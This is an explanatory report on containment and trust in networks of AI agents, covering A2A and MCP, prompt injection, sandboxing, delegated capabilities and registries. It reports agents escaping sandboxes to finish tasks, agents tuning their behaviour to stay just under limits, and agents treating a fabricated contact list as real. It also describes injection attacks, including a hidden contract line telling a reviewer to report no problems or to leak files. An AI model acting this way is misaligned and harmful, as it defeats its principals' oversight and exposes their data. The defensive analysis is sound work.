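# Containment and trust in networks of AI agents: isolation, registries, certification and tests

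## How AI agents connect, and how one can harm the others

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it plan, use tools and act over several steps. It can search a database, send a message, read what comes back and try something else, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Most agents so far have worked alone or with other agents of the same principal, but since 2025 shared technical standards have let one company's agent find another company's agent, give it a task and act on the answer. The first company then depends on a third-party agent, one that it did not build and cannot inspect. Because agents act on text they receive from each other, one hostile or compromised agent can do damage well beyond its own principal's affairs.

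Connections between agents still seem to be uncommon. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, found that few of the firms they consulted were deliberately connecting agents to one another in mid-2026. Firms kept customer-facing agents within narrow limits, though consumers' own agents were starting to appear as users of those services. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains for agents that advertise themselves under the main standard, and collected 310 advertisements. The public network was therefore still small, although the real number of agents is larger because the probe misses those that firms list only privately.

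### Two protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Before MCP, each model needed a separate connector for each tool, so ten models and ten tools could need a hundred connectors. With a shared standard they need twenty, one for each model and each tool. A program that offers tools under MCP describes each one in plain language, and the model reads these descriptions to decide which tool to call.

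The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, connects one agent to another. According to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, while A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another. The same program often does both. Version 1.0 of A2A dates from March 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation has housed both protocols since August.

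Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) argue in *A2ABreak*, a security analysis of A2A, that the important difference between MCP and A2A is the trust each protocol assumes. They describe an MCP tool as a subordinate controlled by the software that calls it, and an A2A agent as an independent peer whose inner workings the protocol deliberately hides. The distinction doesn't always hold, since a tool can also belong to a stranger. The November 2025 MCP specification, as quoted in *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, tells developers to treat tool descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". In the July 2026 version, every request carries the client's identity, but in an example on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this identity is a name and version number that the client supplies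 about itself.

A2A also specifies how agents connect but not whether they should trust each other. As Guirao Aguilera and colleagues read it, the specification gives no binding guidance on whether to believe what an agent advertises, beyond a check that the advertisement has the right format.

### One task, from search to answer

Suppose a company's planning agent has to get a supplier's contract checked before signature, and looks for a contract-review agent to do it.

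The planning agent needs an address to start from. A2A does not define how agents find each other, so the address may come from a fixed location on the provider's website, a setting an engineer entered, or a registry, which is a list of agents that others consult before connecting. If the planning agent uses a registry, the company is trusting whoever keeps the list to keep out impostors and frauds.

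The planning agent then fetches the agent card, a machine-readable file in which the provider states what its agent does and how to reach it. Version 1.0 defines fourteen fields. Eight are compulsory, including a name, a description, a list of skills and the addresses at which the agent takes requests. The provider's name, the required login method and a cryptographic signature are optional. The two sides have not yet established any trust when the card is fetched. According to *Card Signing*, a documentation page for the agent-building framework AG2, the card is the client's only source of truth about the remote agent, and anyone who can substitute a false card can send the client's calls to another machine, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks. A signature would expose the substitution, but the protocol does not require providers to sign, and in AG2's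 software the client must turn on signature checking separately.

Next the card's free text goes into the planning agent's language model, which uses it to choose a provider. The company is then relying on two unsafe assumptions, that the description is true and that it is only a description. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list ten ways to abuse a card, including an unsupported claim of "94.7% accuracy", a weather assistant that also offers cryptocurrency transactions, and a direct order to ignore previous instructions. Honest providers also write to persuade, and Ghumare advises developers that the examples in a skill entry are "closer to product copy than to documentation".

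The plain order is a case of prompt injection, which means placing text in an agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that the developer's rules, the user's request and any outside material all enter the same context window, the stretch of text from which the model produces its next output. Injection works because nothing in that window reliably separates commands from data. Filters help, but their accuracy varies widely. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had a second language model screen cards before use. Their best model caught 97.0 per cent of the attacks they had planted in real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of harmless ones. On a separate set of artificial cards, nine models caught between 25.8 and 92.3 per cent of attacks. A filter that checks only the card also has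 little evidence that a plausible, well-phrased claim is false.

Having chosen, the planning agent logs in and sends the contract. The login covers one connection at a time. If the review agent passes a clause on to a translation agent, nothing in the protocol lets the translation agent confirm on whose behalf the request began, and Lotfi and colleagues show how a malicious go-between could quietly collect credentials from such a chain. The gap also troubles people with no attacker in sight. Schifter (2026), in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, describes moving three specialist agents at Eon, a cloud data company, behind A2A, and complains that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person asking. (She would choose it again.)

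After the company sends the contract, it can see through A2A whether the task is under way, finished, failed or waiting for something, but it cannot see the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This is commercially useful because firms can sell a service without revealing how it works. But the company has to assume that the review agent keeps the contract confidential and uses it only for the review. The review agent can also pause any number of times to request another document or a new login, and the company has to assume that each request is necessary.

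When the review comes back, the planning agent reads it into the same context window it will use to decide whether to recommend signing. The company assumes that the review is correct and contains no instructions of its own. Checking is hard even for a human because, as Schifter also complains, an answer arrives with too little information about its origins for a second person to verify it.

A provider could abuse nearly all of these assumptions without breaking a rule. Lotfi and colleagues converted the A2A specification into a formal model of 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for attacks that a party could carry out while obeying every requirement and using every optional safeguard, including card signing. Eleven attacks remained after expert review. In one of them, an agent advertises skills it does not have, receives confidential material and returns a fabricated result,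 and the protocol registers no error. The study examined the specification rather than products in use, and a careful developer can add checks that the standard does not require.

### Four kinds of bad member

The contract-review agent could let the company down in four quite different ways.

The harmful agent might be a hostile entrant, which its operator set up to cheat. This is easy to do. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a domain is cheap to register, the location for the agent's card is public knowledge, and the attacker does not have to break into anything.

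The harmful agent might be an honest one under someone else's influence. The supplier who drafted the contract could hide a line in it telling any reviewing agent to report no problems, and neither the review agent's operator nor the company would necessarily notice. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, though the count doesn't show how many worked. An attacker can also break into the provider's website and replace its card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider this worse than a hostile newcomer, because the attacker benefits from any vetting the provider passed earlier. A compromised agent may also pass the attacker's instructions to agents that read its output.

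An agent might also pose as one from a reputable provider. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) lists both forged replies to agent searches and look-alike agents that divert tasks. Signatures are most useful against impostors, provided the client checks them against a key it already associates with the real provider. They help less against a look-alike with a slightly different name, because it can validly sign its own card.

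Finally, the agent might be wrong even when no attacker is involved. It might miss a liability clause and report that the contract has no problems. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) observe in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that a plausible falsehood is a nuisance in a chatbot but can make a whole system fail once agents act on it. Asking a second agent helps less than one would hope, because it may make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

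In all four cases the planning agent may receive the same confident report, but the remedies have little in common. The threat of penalties might deter an operator from cheating, but it would do nothing if the operator does not know that someone has hijacked the agent.

### Who it is, what it may do, how it will behave

Discussions of trust between agents often run together three questions: who an agent is, what it may do, and whether it will behave well.

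Identity concerns who is behind an agent or a message. A valid signature on a card helps establish this, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that it establishes little else, since a genuine, correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims. Authorisation concerns what an agent is permitted to do. Reid and colleagues define it as ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal. Delegation, in which one agent hands a task and some of its permissions to another, makes this harder because receiving agents tend to assume that someone earlier in the chain has approved the request. An agent with few permissions may then get an agent with more permissions to do what it could not do itself. Trustworthiness concerns how an agent is likely to behave, and a credential can at most provide some evidence of that.

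The distinction matters because only one of the four bad members, the impostor, fails a sound identity check. The hostile entrant can present genuine credentials in its own name, and the hijacked agent and the mistaken one can have both a true identity and proper permission to read the contract. Zhu and colleagues blur the distinction by putting identity and declared capability under one of their five headings for trust in agent networks. A cryptographic key can establish who published the claim to review contracts, but it takes a test or a record of past work to show that the agent can actually do it.

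### What control a principal loses

How much a principal can do about these harms depends on what authority it shares with the other party. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. If the planning agent and the review agent both belong to the company, it can set their permissions, read their logs, test them together and switch either off. The company bases its trust on provenance, meaning that it knows where each agent came from. Agents still make mistakes and follow injected instructions, but one organisation has the authority to intervene anywhere.

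Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or which a mediator such as a marketplace sets. The company still controls its own agent but can no longer inspect, change or stop the other one. Each side's logs and monitoring end at its own boundary unless the shared framework connects them. The company still has a counterparty with obligations and someone to complain to, but mistakes are harder to undo. Once the contract has crossed the boundary, the company cannot recall it alone and has to rely on cooperation, a dispute procedure or the courts, all of which are far slower than agents.

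In open environments, no central body governs the agents, so there may be no shared rulebook, no agreed procedure for disputes and no one with the power to expel an offender. Participants can voluntarily adopt common standards and build public infrastructure to support them, but strangers distrust each other by default, and each party has to contain and verify every interaction.

Reid and colleagues describe moving from one tier to the next as an organisation's own choice, but they also warn of a case that does not fit this description well. A firm may build a service for human customers and classify it under singular governance. If a customer then sends an agent, the firm is dealing with a machine it does not control, under rules it did not write.

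### Four views of what to do

Proposals for dealing with bad members of a network take four broad approaches, which differ mostly in emphasis, and many designs combine them. Advocates of containment expect some agent to go wrong whatever the precautions, so they limit what any agent can reach. Advocates of registration would admit only agents whose operators have identified themselves and listed the agent where others can check it. Advocates of testing argue that a buyer cannot see an agent's quality in advance, so outside agents should earn access by showing what they can do. Others would judge agents by their record and by what their operators stand to lose if that record turns bad.

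The views differ on questions that evidence can partly settle. If harm spreads quickly between agents, checks on entry do little once one member of the network is compromised, and the case for containment is stronger. Registration is worthwhile only if registries keep bad agents out in practice. Testing is worthwhile only if agents that pass continue to behave as they did in the test, but a provider may change an agent's model, instructions or tools afterward. It also matters who controls admission, because they decide which agents may do business at all, and a platform company, an industry body and a government would each have different interests.

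## Limiting what a compromised agent can reach

Advocates of containment start from the prediction that in a large network, some agent will always be under an attacker's influence and nobody will know which one. Simple arithmetic supports this. If attackers have a 1 per cent chance of hijacking any given agent in a month, and those chances are independent, the probability that they hijack at least one agent in a network of 300 that month is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Cutting the risk per agent tenfold lowers the monthly probability to 26 per cent, but the probability over a year is still 97 per cent.

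Better filters do not help if attackers adapt to them. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, cites a study in which human attackers got past all twelve of the published defences against prompt injection it tested. The guide advises defenders to "assume breach", as security teams began to do about a decade ago when they stopped trying to block every piece of malware and concentrated on limiting what it could do once inside. Sophos sells some of the kinds of tools the guide recommends. Reid and colleagues similarly advise firms in open environments to treat any counterparty as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

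*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on agents and argues that failures which look unrelated, such as a poisoned memory and a misused tool, often have the same cause: something crossed a boundary and gained authority it should not have had. The paper recommends enforcing those boundaries in software, because a written instruction to the model is easy to override. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, assumes that no single safeguard will be enough and includes containment in a larger design for a market of agents.

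The best argument for containment is that it works even when nobody knows why an agent is misbehaving. A hostile entrant, a hijacked agent, an impostor and an honest agent that makes mistakes call for different remedies, but none of them can delete a database it cannot reach. It is harder to judge how urgently containment is needed. When McKerchar wrote, the best-known injection attacks were still research demonstrations, although Google had found 32 per cent more malicious injection attempts on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025.

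### Separate environments, memory and permissions

The line hidden in the supplier's contract for the review agent could also order the agent to send its other files to an outside address.

A sandbox limits which files an agent's program can read or change and which parts of the network it can reach. If the review agent runs in a fresh sandbox that holds only this contract, it has no other files to send. McKerchar considers sandboxing the most mature of the available measures, but most agent software leaves it off by default. Agents have also escaped from sandboxes, sometimes with no attacker involved, because they could not finish their task inside. A sandbox also does not limit how an agent uses the tools and passwords it needs for its work, so an agent with a password and an internet connection can still leak the password.

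Agents' memory also needs to be isolated. An injected instruction that exists only in the context window disappears when the session ends, but if the agent saves it to long-term memory, it returns every time that memory is loaded, and any agent sharing the store may pick it up. Wibowo and Polyzos therefore recommend treating every memory store as a trust boundary, with controls on who can write to it and checks on what agents retrieve. Reid and colleagues suggest a separate context for each task and each principal, partly for confidentiality. They cite tests of meeting summaries in which models leaked private information about 40 per cent of the time despite explicit instructions not to.

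Shared storage can cause problems even without an attacker. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. Separate storage would have kept the file from misleading the other agents, but it would also have kept them from working on shared documents, which was much of the reason for putting them together.

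Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, an agent registers a role, such as data analyst, and the market's software allows it only the tools and database tables for that role. McKerchar describes a set-up that keeps passwords from the agent. The agent asks for a tool by name, and a separate program supplies the password. But if the agent still writes the network request, a hijacked agent can direct the request, password included, to the attacker's machine. A stricter version fixes the request's address and format in advance and lets the agent choose only the tool and a few parameters.

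Even under perfect least privilege, an agent can abuse the permissions it needs. The review agent has to read the contract and return a verdict, so no permission scheme can stop it from returning a false one. McKerchar cites a rule of thumb called the Agents Rule of Two, which says an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems and change anything outside itself. The review agent already reads untrusted text and confidential material, so under this rule it shouldn't also be able to make payments or send emails.

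### Permissions that shrink at each delegation

Least privilege is hard to maintain once agents delegate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is given the subtask of summarising something and inherits the right to edit it, because nothing in the handover removed that right. OAuth, the most widely deployed standard for granting one program access to another, makes the problem worse. According to *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, only the server that issued an OAuth token can narrow the access it grants. An agent that wants to delegate a small part of its authority must go back to the server each time or hand over more than it should.

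A capability, an alternative that predates OAuth, is an unforgeable token that gives its bearer specific permissions. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) traces the idea to the computer scientists Dennis and Van Horn. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are capabilities that any holder can narrow before passing them on. To add a restriction, the holder runs it and the token's current signature through a one-way function, and the result becomes the new signature. Later holders can add more restrictions but can't remove earlier ones, because that would require reversing the function. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats macaroons as the closest forerunner of its own design for agents.

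In the contract example, the planning agent might start with permission to read the whole contracts folder and spend 500 dollars during the week. It gives the review agent a token to read this one contract and spend up to 20 dollars before six o'clock. The review agent needs help with a clause in German, so it gives a translation agent a token to read clause 14 once, within ten minutes, and spend nothing. If *A*₀, *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the three agents' sets of permissions, then *A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀, and each further delegation can only keep the set the same or shrink it. If the translation agent is hijacked and requests the rest of the contract, the file server refuses, even if nobody has noticed the hijacking.

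*AgentCap* (2026) describes a scheme in which each delegating agent signs the token it passes on. The server would check the chain from the last token back to the first, verifying every signature and confirming that each token is no broader than its parent and that nobody has cancelled it. If any check fails, the whole chain is invalid. The server may not rely on an earlier check. An administrator also decides which types of agent may delegate to which, and over how many steps.

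Somebody still has to decide which permissions to remove. People give agents tasks in ordinary language, and *CAPMAS* (2026), another design based on macaroons, acknowledges that no system can derive the perfect minimum set of permissions from an arbitrary request. It therefore treats the choice as a search problem instead of asking a language model to work out the permissions each time. A poor match would give the agent too much authority, or too little to finish the task. A restriction also works only if the server that receives the token understands it, which is harder to ensure between organisations. *AIP* describes macaroons as well suited to a single organisation whose servers all trust each other, but less suited to wider networks.

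Shrinking tokens also don't stop an agent from using another agent's authority. If the translation agent persuades an agent with broader access to fetch the contract using that agent's token, every token in the chain remains valid. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues respond by requiring a fresh check, at every sensitive action, that the principal has approved it. They show why a check at the start isn't enough with the example of a buyer who authorises a purchasing agent to spend 20,000 dollars, then corrects the limit to 10,000 partway through a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only on the first day, so it closes the deal above the new one.

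### Channels, limits and labels

A company can also restrict which agents may contact each other. The review agent might be allowed only to answer the planning agent and consult one translation service. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a whole market this way, so that an agent in the code-running section could call an agent in the data-access section only through a slow, monitored gateway.

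A list of permitted contacts stops a hijacked agent from writing to strangers only if the agent cannot change the list. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs, in which an injected instruction led an agent to set up a new chat connection and then take messages from the attacker over Telegram. Injected instructions can also travel inside a permitted message or a shared file. Fixed message formats reduce the room for them. A review that consists of a verdict and a list of clause numbers can carry very little else, but a single field for free comments is enough to let instructions through again.

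Rate and spending limits cap how many messages an agent may send, how many tools it may call and how much money it may commit in a given period. They give its principal more time to respond and limit some losses. If an agent can spend at most 100 dollars an hour and its principal discovers the problem after six hours, the principal loses at most 600 dollars. These limits don't protect confidential data as well, because a single email can be enough to leak it. Fixed limits are also easy to stay under. Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to adjust their behaviour until it sits just below any known threshold, so they propose hiding the thresholds and changing them. If a limit applies to each agent and not to the operator, an operator with twenty agents also gets twenty times the allowance.

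Labels preserve a record of where text came from, which is otherwise lost as agents pass it around. In taint tracing, software labels each piece of data when it enters the system and keeps the label through every later step. The company could then require that nothing from a supplier's document determines where a payment goes. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, enforces such rules in a separate program, so they hold even when an injection has taken control of the model. McKerchar considers it potentially the strongest defence available, but found no mainstream agent software that had adopted it.

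A label records where a statement came from but doesn't help in deciding whether it is true. Labels may also be lost when an agent summarises or retrieves material, which Jing and colleagues list as an open question. A summary of ten documents has ten origins, and a system that applies the strictest applicable rule to the summary may soon treat nearly everything as suspect. Once text passes to another organisation, the reliability of its label depends on that organisation's record-keeping.

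### Quarantine and recovery

Quarantine cuts an agent off from the others when its behaviour looks wrong. It can stop an outbreak that earlier measures let through, but only after the problem is detected, and a hijacked review agent that returns plausible reviews is hard to detect. Cutting off one agent may not be enough. Reid and colleagues point out that it may have started others, which keep running after it stops. They recommend passing shutdown orders down the chain and giving each agent a fixed lifespan as a fallback. Quarantine also depends on revoking the agent's credentials, since other firms will keep accepting them until they learn of the problem.

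Quarantine can also be preventive. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that has no permissions to act and only reads untrusted material and paraphrases it for the other agents. If the material contains an injected order to transfer money, this agent cannot carry it out, and its paraphrase will often omit the order. But a false claim about a contract would probably survive the paraphrase.

After an attack, the principal has to restore the agent to a clean state, usually from a copy saved before the compromise. If nobody knows when the compromise began, the saved copy may also be compromised. Jing and colleagues warn that recovery is much harder with several agents than with one, because the attacker's text may survive in shared memory or in stored search results. If the company restores the planning agent but not the shared store, the agent may read the same instruction again.

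Restoring a saved copy cannot undo a leak or bring back goods that have already shipped. For transactions, Reid and colleagues suggest a waiting period before a deal becomes final, which gives up some of the speed that made agents attractive. They also note that when a failure spreads across several platforms, no single operator can halt it. The operators have no forum for acting together, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped the others' business.

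### A simple model of spread

Epidemiologists' arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much these measures must achieve. Suppose a compromised agent contacts *c* other agents before someone cuts it off, and takes over each one with probability *p*. On average it then compromises

*R* = *c* × *p*

new agents. Each of those compromises *R* more, so the expected number of new cases in round *k* is *Rᵏ*, and the expected total after *n* rounds, including the first agent, is 1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *Rⁿ*.

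With *c* = 8 and *p* = 0.25, *R* is 2, and the expected total after five rounds is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 agents. If the defenders halve both numbers, so that *c* = 4 and *p* = 0.125, *R* falls to 0.5. The expected total then converges to 1/(1 − *R*) = 2 however long the outbreak continues, so on average only one agent beyond the first is affected. Halving only one of the numbers would leave *R* at exactly 1, with an expected total of six agents after five rounds that keeps growing.

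In the model, contact lists, rate limits and quick quarantine reduce *c*. An agent that sends four messages an hour and runs for two hours before detection has *c* = 8. Detecting it after one hour would halve *c*, as would halving its message rate. Filters, fixed formats and reader agents without permissions reduce *p*. Least privilege and shrinking tokens have little effect on *R*, but they reduce the damage that each compromised agent can do. An infection could therefore reach nearly every agent and do limited damage, or cause a catastrophe without spreading beyond the first.

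The figure of 63 is an average, and individual outcomes vary widely. With *c* = 8 and *p* = 0.25, the first agent fails to compromise any others about 10 per cent of the time (0.75⁸), and about 15 per cent of all outbreaks die out without intervention. The rest grow to more than 63 on average.

The model leaves out overlapping contacts. Two compromised agents may well write to the same third agent, which counts as only one new victim, so real outbreaks grow more slowly than the formula implies. The model also assumes an unlimited population, so it can give a total of 63 victims even for a network of 50 agents.

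Unequal numbers of links, by contrast, raise *R*. Suppose nine agents in ten have 4 contacts and the tenth has 44. The average is still 8. But if well-connected agents receive messages in proportion to the number they send, 55 per cent of all messages go to them, and the recipient of a message has 26 contacts on average. With *p* unchanged at 0.25, *R* is about 6.5 instead of 2. Limiting the few busiest agents may therefore matter more than limiting every agent a little, though finding the size of the effect requires measurements on real networks.

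### Agreement among agents that may lie

A company can also depend less on any one agent by asking several and acting on what they agree on. Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem for decades. A group is Byzantine fault tolerant if its honest members still reach the same decision when up to *f* members fail in arbitrary ways, such as by sending different answers to different members. If members don't sign their messages cryptographically, the group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members, so it needs four to tolerate one faulty member and seven to tolerate two.

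The case of three agents shows why. A coordinator sends an order, either "sign" or "reject", to agents A and B, which then compare what they received. An honest agent must obey an honest coordinator, and if A and B are both honest they must make the same decision. Suppose A receives "sign" and B reports having received "reject". B may be lying, in which case A must obey the coordinator and sign. Or the coordinator may have sent two different orders. A has the same evidence in both cases, so it has to sign in both. By the same reasoning, B has to reject if it really did receive "reject". So when the coordinator is the liar, A and B make opposite decisions even though both are honest.

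Adding a fourth member solves the problem. Three agents now receive orders, tell each other what they received, and each follow the majority of the three orders they know about. If the coordinator is honest, a single lying agent is outnumbered. If the coordinator is the liar, the three agents are all honest, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same majority. In general, tolerating *f* liars requires at least 3*f* + 1 members, because a group of 3*f* or fewer can be divided into three blocs of at most *f* members, and a bloc of liars can then cause the same problem as one liar among three. Signatures relax this requirement, since B can no longer invent an order and two contradictory signed orders expose the coordinator. The requirement returns if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, because the agents cannot tell whether a silent member is lying or just slow.

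Counting how many failed agents a group can tolerate is only useful if the agents fail separately. Suppose a group of four can tolerate one failure, and each agent has a 10 per cent chance of failing on a given contract. If the failures are independent, two or more agents fail about 5 per cent of the time. If all four run on the same model and the same hidden line hijacks them all, the group fails 10 per cent of the time, as often as one agent alone. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes this objection to simple voting among language models, and proposes measuring how often pairs of agents fail together and choosing the voters accordingly. Using different models helps, but their errors still overlap to some extent because they often share training data.

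*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) raises two more objections. Two honest agents may word the same judgement differently or reach different judgements, so a discrepancy no longer proves that either is faulty. The classical theory also assumes that the number of faulty agents, *f*, is fixed, but in an outbreak with *R* above 1, the number of compromised agents rises while the group is still deliberating.

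*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports experiments that seem to contradict this. Groups of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems kept working with as many as six malicious members, or 85.7 per cent of the group. This is probably because an agent can redo the arithmetic and ignore a wrong majority. The classical theorem concerns members that have only each other's messages to go on. Contract review falls between these cases, because an agent can reread a clause but cannot prove that its reading is right. Even perfect agreement would not show that the agents are right, since they may all have missed the same liability clause.

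### A layered market for agents

Tomašev and colleagues combine most of these measures in one design with four layers. They mainly worry about what they call patchwork AGI, the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. They have in mind a much larger network than today's, but most of the design would also apply to ordinary fraud and hijacking.

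Market design comes first, and would keep the market apart from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways, and humans would approve outputs that affect the real world. Each agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner, a registered role with matching permissions, and a tamper-resistant record of what it did. Circuit breakers, like those stock exchanges use to interrupt a crash, would respond to warning signs in stages, from higher fees for one unusually active agent to a pause in all non-essential activity.

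To meet a baseline of safety, each agent would also need a certificate of resistance to attack before entering, its own sandbox inside the market's larger one, and an off switch that also stops any work it has delegated. A third layer, monitoring and oversight, consists of automated risk tracking, independent human overseers who can intervene, continual test attacks, and tools to reconstruct failures. The fourth layer, law and regulation, surrounds the other three and covers liability, insurance, common standards, limits on how much computing power one group of agents can accumulate, and international coordination.

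If the supplier's hidden line got past the review agent's defences, the market's gateway could still block the outgoing files. If the gateway failed, monitors might notice the unusual traffic, and the records would help a court or an insurer decide who should pay. Tomašev and colleagues say this reasoning requires the layers' failures to be largely uncorrelated. If each of four layers independently misses one attack in ten, one attack in ten thousand gets past them all. If the layers share a weakness, the figure could be as high as one in ten.

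The condition may be hard to meet, because the design uses language models to filter incoming messages, judge whether an agent has completed its task and help monitor the market, and one well-made injection might deceive all three. Tomašev and colleagues say the AI judges would need protection from manipulation. Firewalls, spending caps and off switches don't read text, so they should fail for different reasons. Several layers also depend on the central infrastructure, and whoever captured it could disable them together. The paper tests none of this, and says that many of the measures still need development. It also warns that careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers pay more for safety, because safety checks take time and computing power.

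### What isolation costs

Companies connect agents to exchange information and get things done, and every restriction removes some of that benefit. Tomašev and colleagues write that an agent market is valuable because it can affect the outside world, but every channel through which it does so can also let harm out. They call this the leakage problem. McKerchar reports that trial projects have failed because their agents were too restricted to be useful. Reid and colleagues find the same trade-off in open environments, where a tightly limited agent can answer standard customer questions or process claims but lacks the general usefulness of a personal assistant.

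Advocates of containment reply that a boundary can let some things through. Jing and colleagues give each interface a contract that specifies how much trust, authority, capability and access to stored information may pass through it. Crossing the interface violates isolation only when something exceeds those terms. For example, the outside review can enter the company's system as one opinion about the contract awaiting signature, without authority to trigger the signing. Tomašev and colleagues likewise prefer a permeable sandbox, with every channel defined and monitored, to complete insulation.

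Boundaries can also vary with the stakes. McKerchar suggests approving safe, frequent actions automatically and asking a human about rare, irreversible ones. He would start by putting the strictest controls on a company's three to five most sensitive systems. This lets most work continue without waiting for approval, but it depends on people paying attention to the requests that still reach them. McKerchar warns that someone who receives fifty requests a day will start clicking through them, and Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents could overwhelm human reviewers by volume alone.

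The reply is most convincing for tasks with a predictable form. A payment has an amount and a recipient, so a gateway can check both. A contract review is useful largely because of its free-text reasoning, which is also the easiest place to hide an instruction. Research or negotiation with unfamiliar partners is even more open-ended. It remains uncertain how much of the usefulness of such work partial boundaries preserve. Jing and colleagues find research on isolation between agents less systematic than research on attacks through users or web pages. They ask that future tests measure how much isolation hinders the task as well as how much harm it prevents.

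## Admitting only identified and registered agents

Containment restricts honest and bad agents alike because it does not distinguish between them. Advocates of registration propose checking agents earlier, when they connect. The planning agent would then deal with a contract-review agent only if it could verify who operates that agent and that its registration is still valid.

The best argument for identifying agents starts with deterrence, since an operator who can be found and sued has more reason to take care. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare identification to number plates, which link cars to drivers. They also expect it to encourage honest business, much as passengers are more willing to get into a stranger's car if a ridesharing company has checked the driver. Anonymity makes it easy for one party to pose as many, and they cite a fraud in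 which one person took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts.

Registration also guards against impostors, the only kind of bad member that fails a sound identity check. It also lets members of a network learn from each other's experience. If 500 firms use a fraudulent review agent, the first proven complaint in a shared register could protect the other 499, which would otherwise discover the fraud only through their own losses.

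Each benefit depends on something a certificate alone does not supply. Deterrence depends on there being a person or company that a victim can find and hold liable. Shutting out impostors requires clients to know which name belongs to the real provider. Removing a bad agent from the register works only if its peers check the register.

### Linking an agent to a responsible party

Agents are not legal entities, so someone else has to be accountable for what they do. Chan and colleagues define identity binding as authenticating an identity, such as that of a person or corporation, and linking it to an agent or its actions. For example, the review provider could show a registry its company documents, and the registry could then tie the company to the key that its agent uses to sign messages. The documents alone would show that the company exists, but not that the agent belongs to it. If the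 registry tied the key to a name without checking it, someone harmed by the agent might trace it to a company that doesn't exist.

Binding an agent to an identity need not make that identity public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when a victim takes legal action, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Or the agent could prove that a real person is responsible for it without revealing who. These arrangements partly address the worry that identification exposes whistleblowers and discourages unpopular ideas, but they leave open who may ask the intermediary for a name and on what grounds. Chan and colleagues still conclude that binding will not suit every use of agents.

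An agent ID is, at minimum, a unique identifier for an agent instance, which is one running copy with its own user, history, memory and tools. The ID may also carry certificates and a bound identity. Chan and colleagues assign IDs to instances because two copies of the same product can behave differently for different users. If an agent divides a harmful task among several sub-agents, IDs could help an investigator trace the sub-agents back to that agent. The OAuth tokens that agents use today are less helpful because each is valid for one service and contains no information about what the agent did elsewhere.

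IDs also create risks. Attackers can steal them, and could use a leaked log of an agent's activity to judge whether the agent is worth hijacking and which websites to plant instructions on. Early adopters may gain little, since an ID is useful only when other parties recognise it.

### The Agent Name Service, step by step

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties an agent's identity to a domain name. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current specification. Courtney works for GoDaddy, which sells domain names and so has a commercial interest in the approach. Suppose the review provider owns example.com and wants to register an agent at review.example.com.

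The provider first proves that it controls the domain. It sends a registration authority the domain name, a version number, at least one address where the agent receives requests, and a request for an identity certificate. The authority responds with a challenge that only someone who controls the domain can meet, such as publishing a random value in the domain's records in DNS, the internet's address directory. Websites already obtain many of their certificates this way.

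The agent then receives two certificates. The server certificate, the ordinary kind that websites use, ties the domain to a cryptographic key. The identity certificate ties a key to a name that includes the version, such as ans://v1.0.0.review.example.com. The provider keeps the matching private keys, which the authority never sees. Whenever the provider changes the agent's software, it must register a new version and obtain a new identity certificate. The old version stays valid until the provider retires it, and the authority sets no deadline for that.

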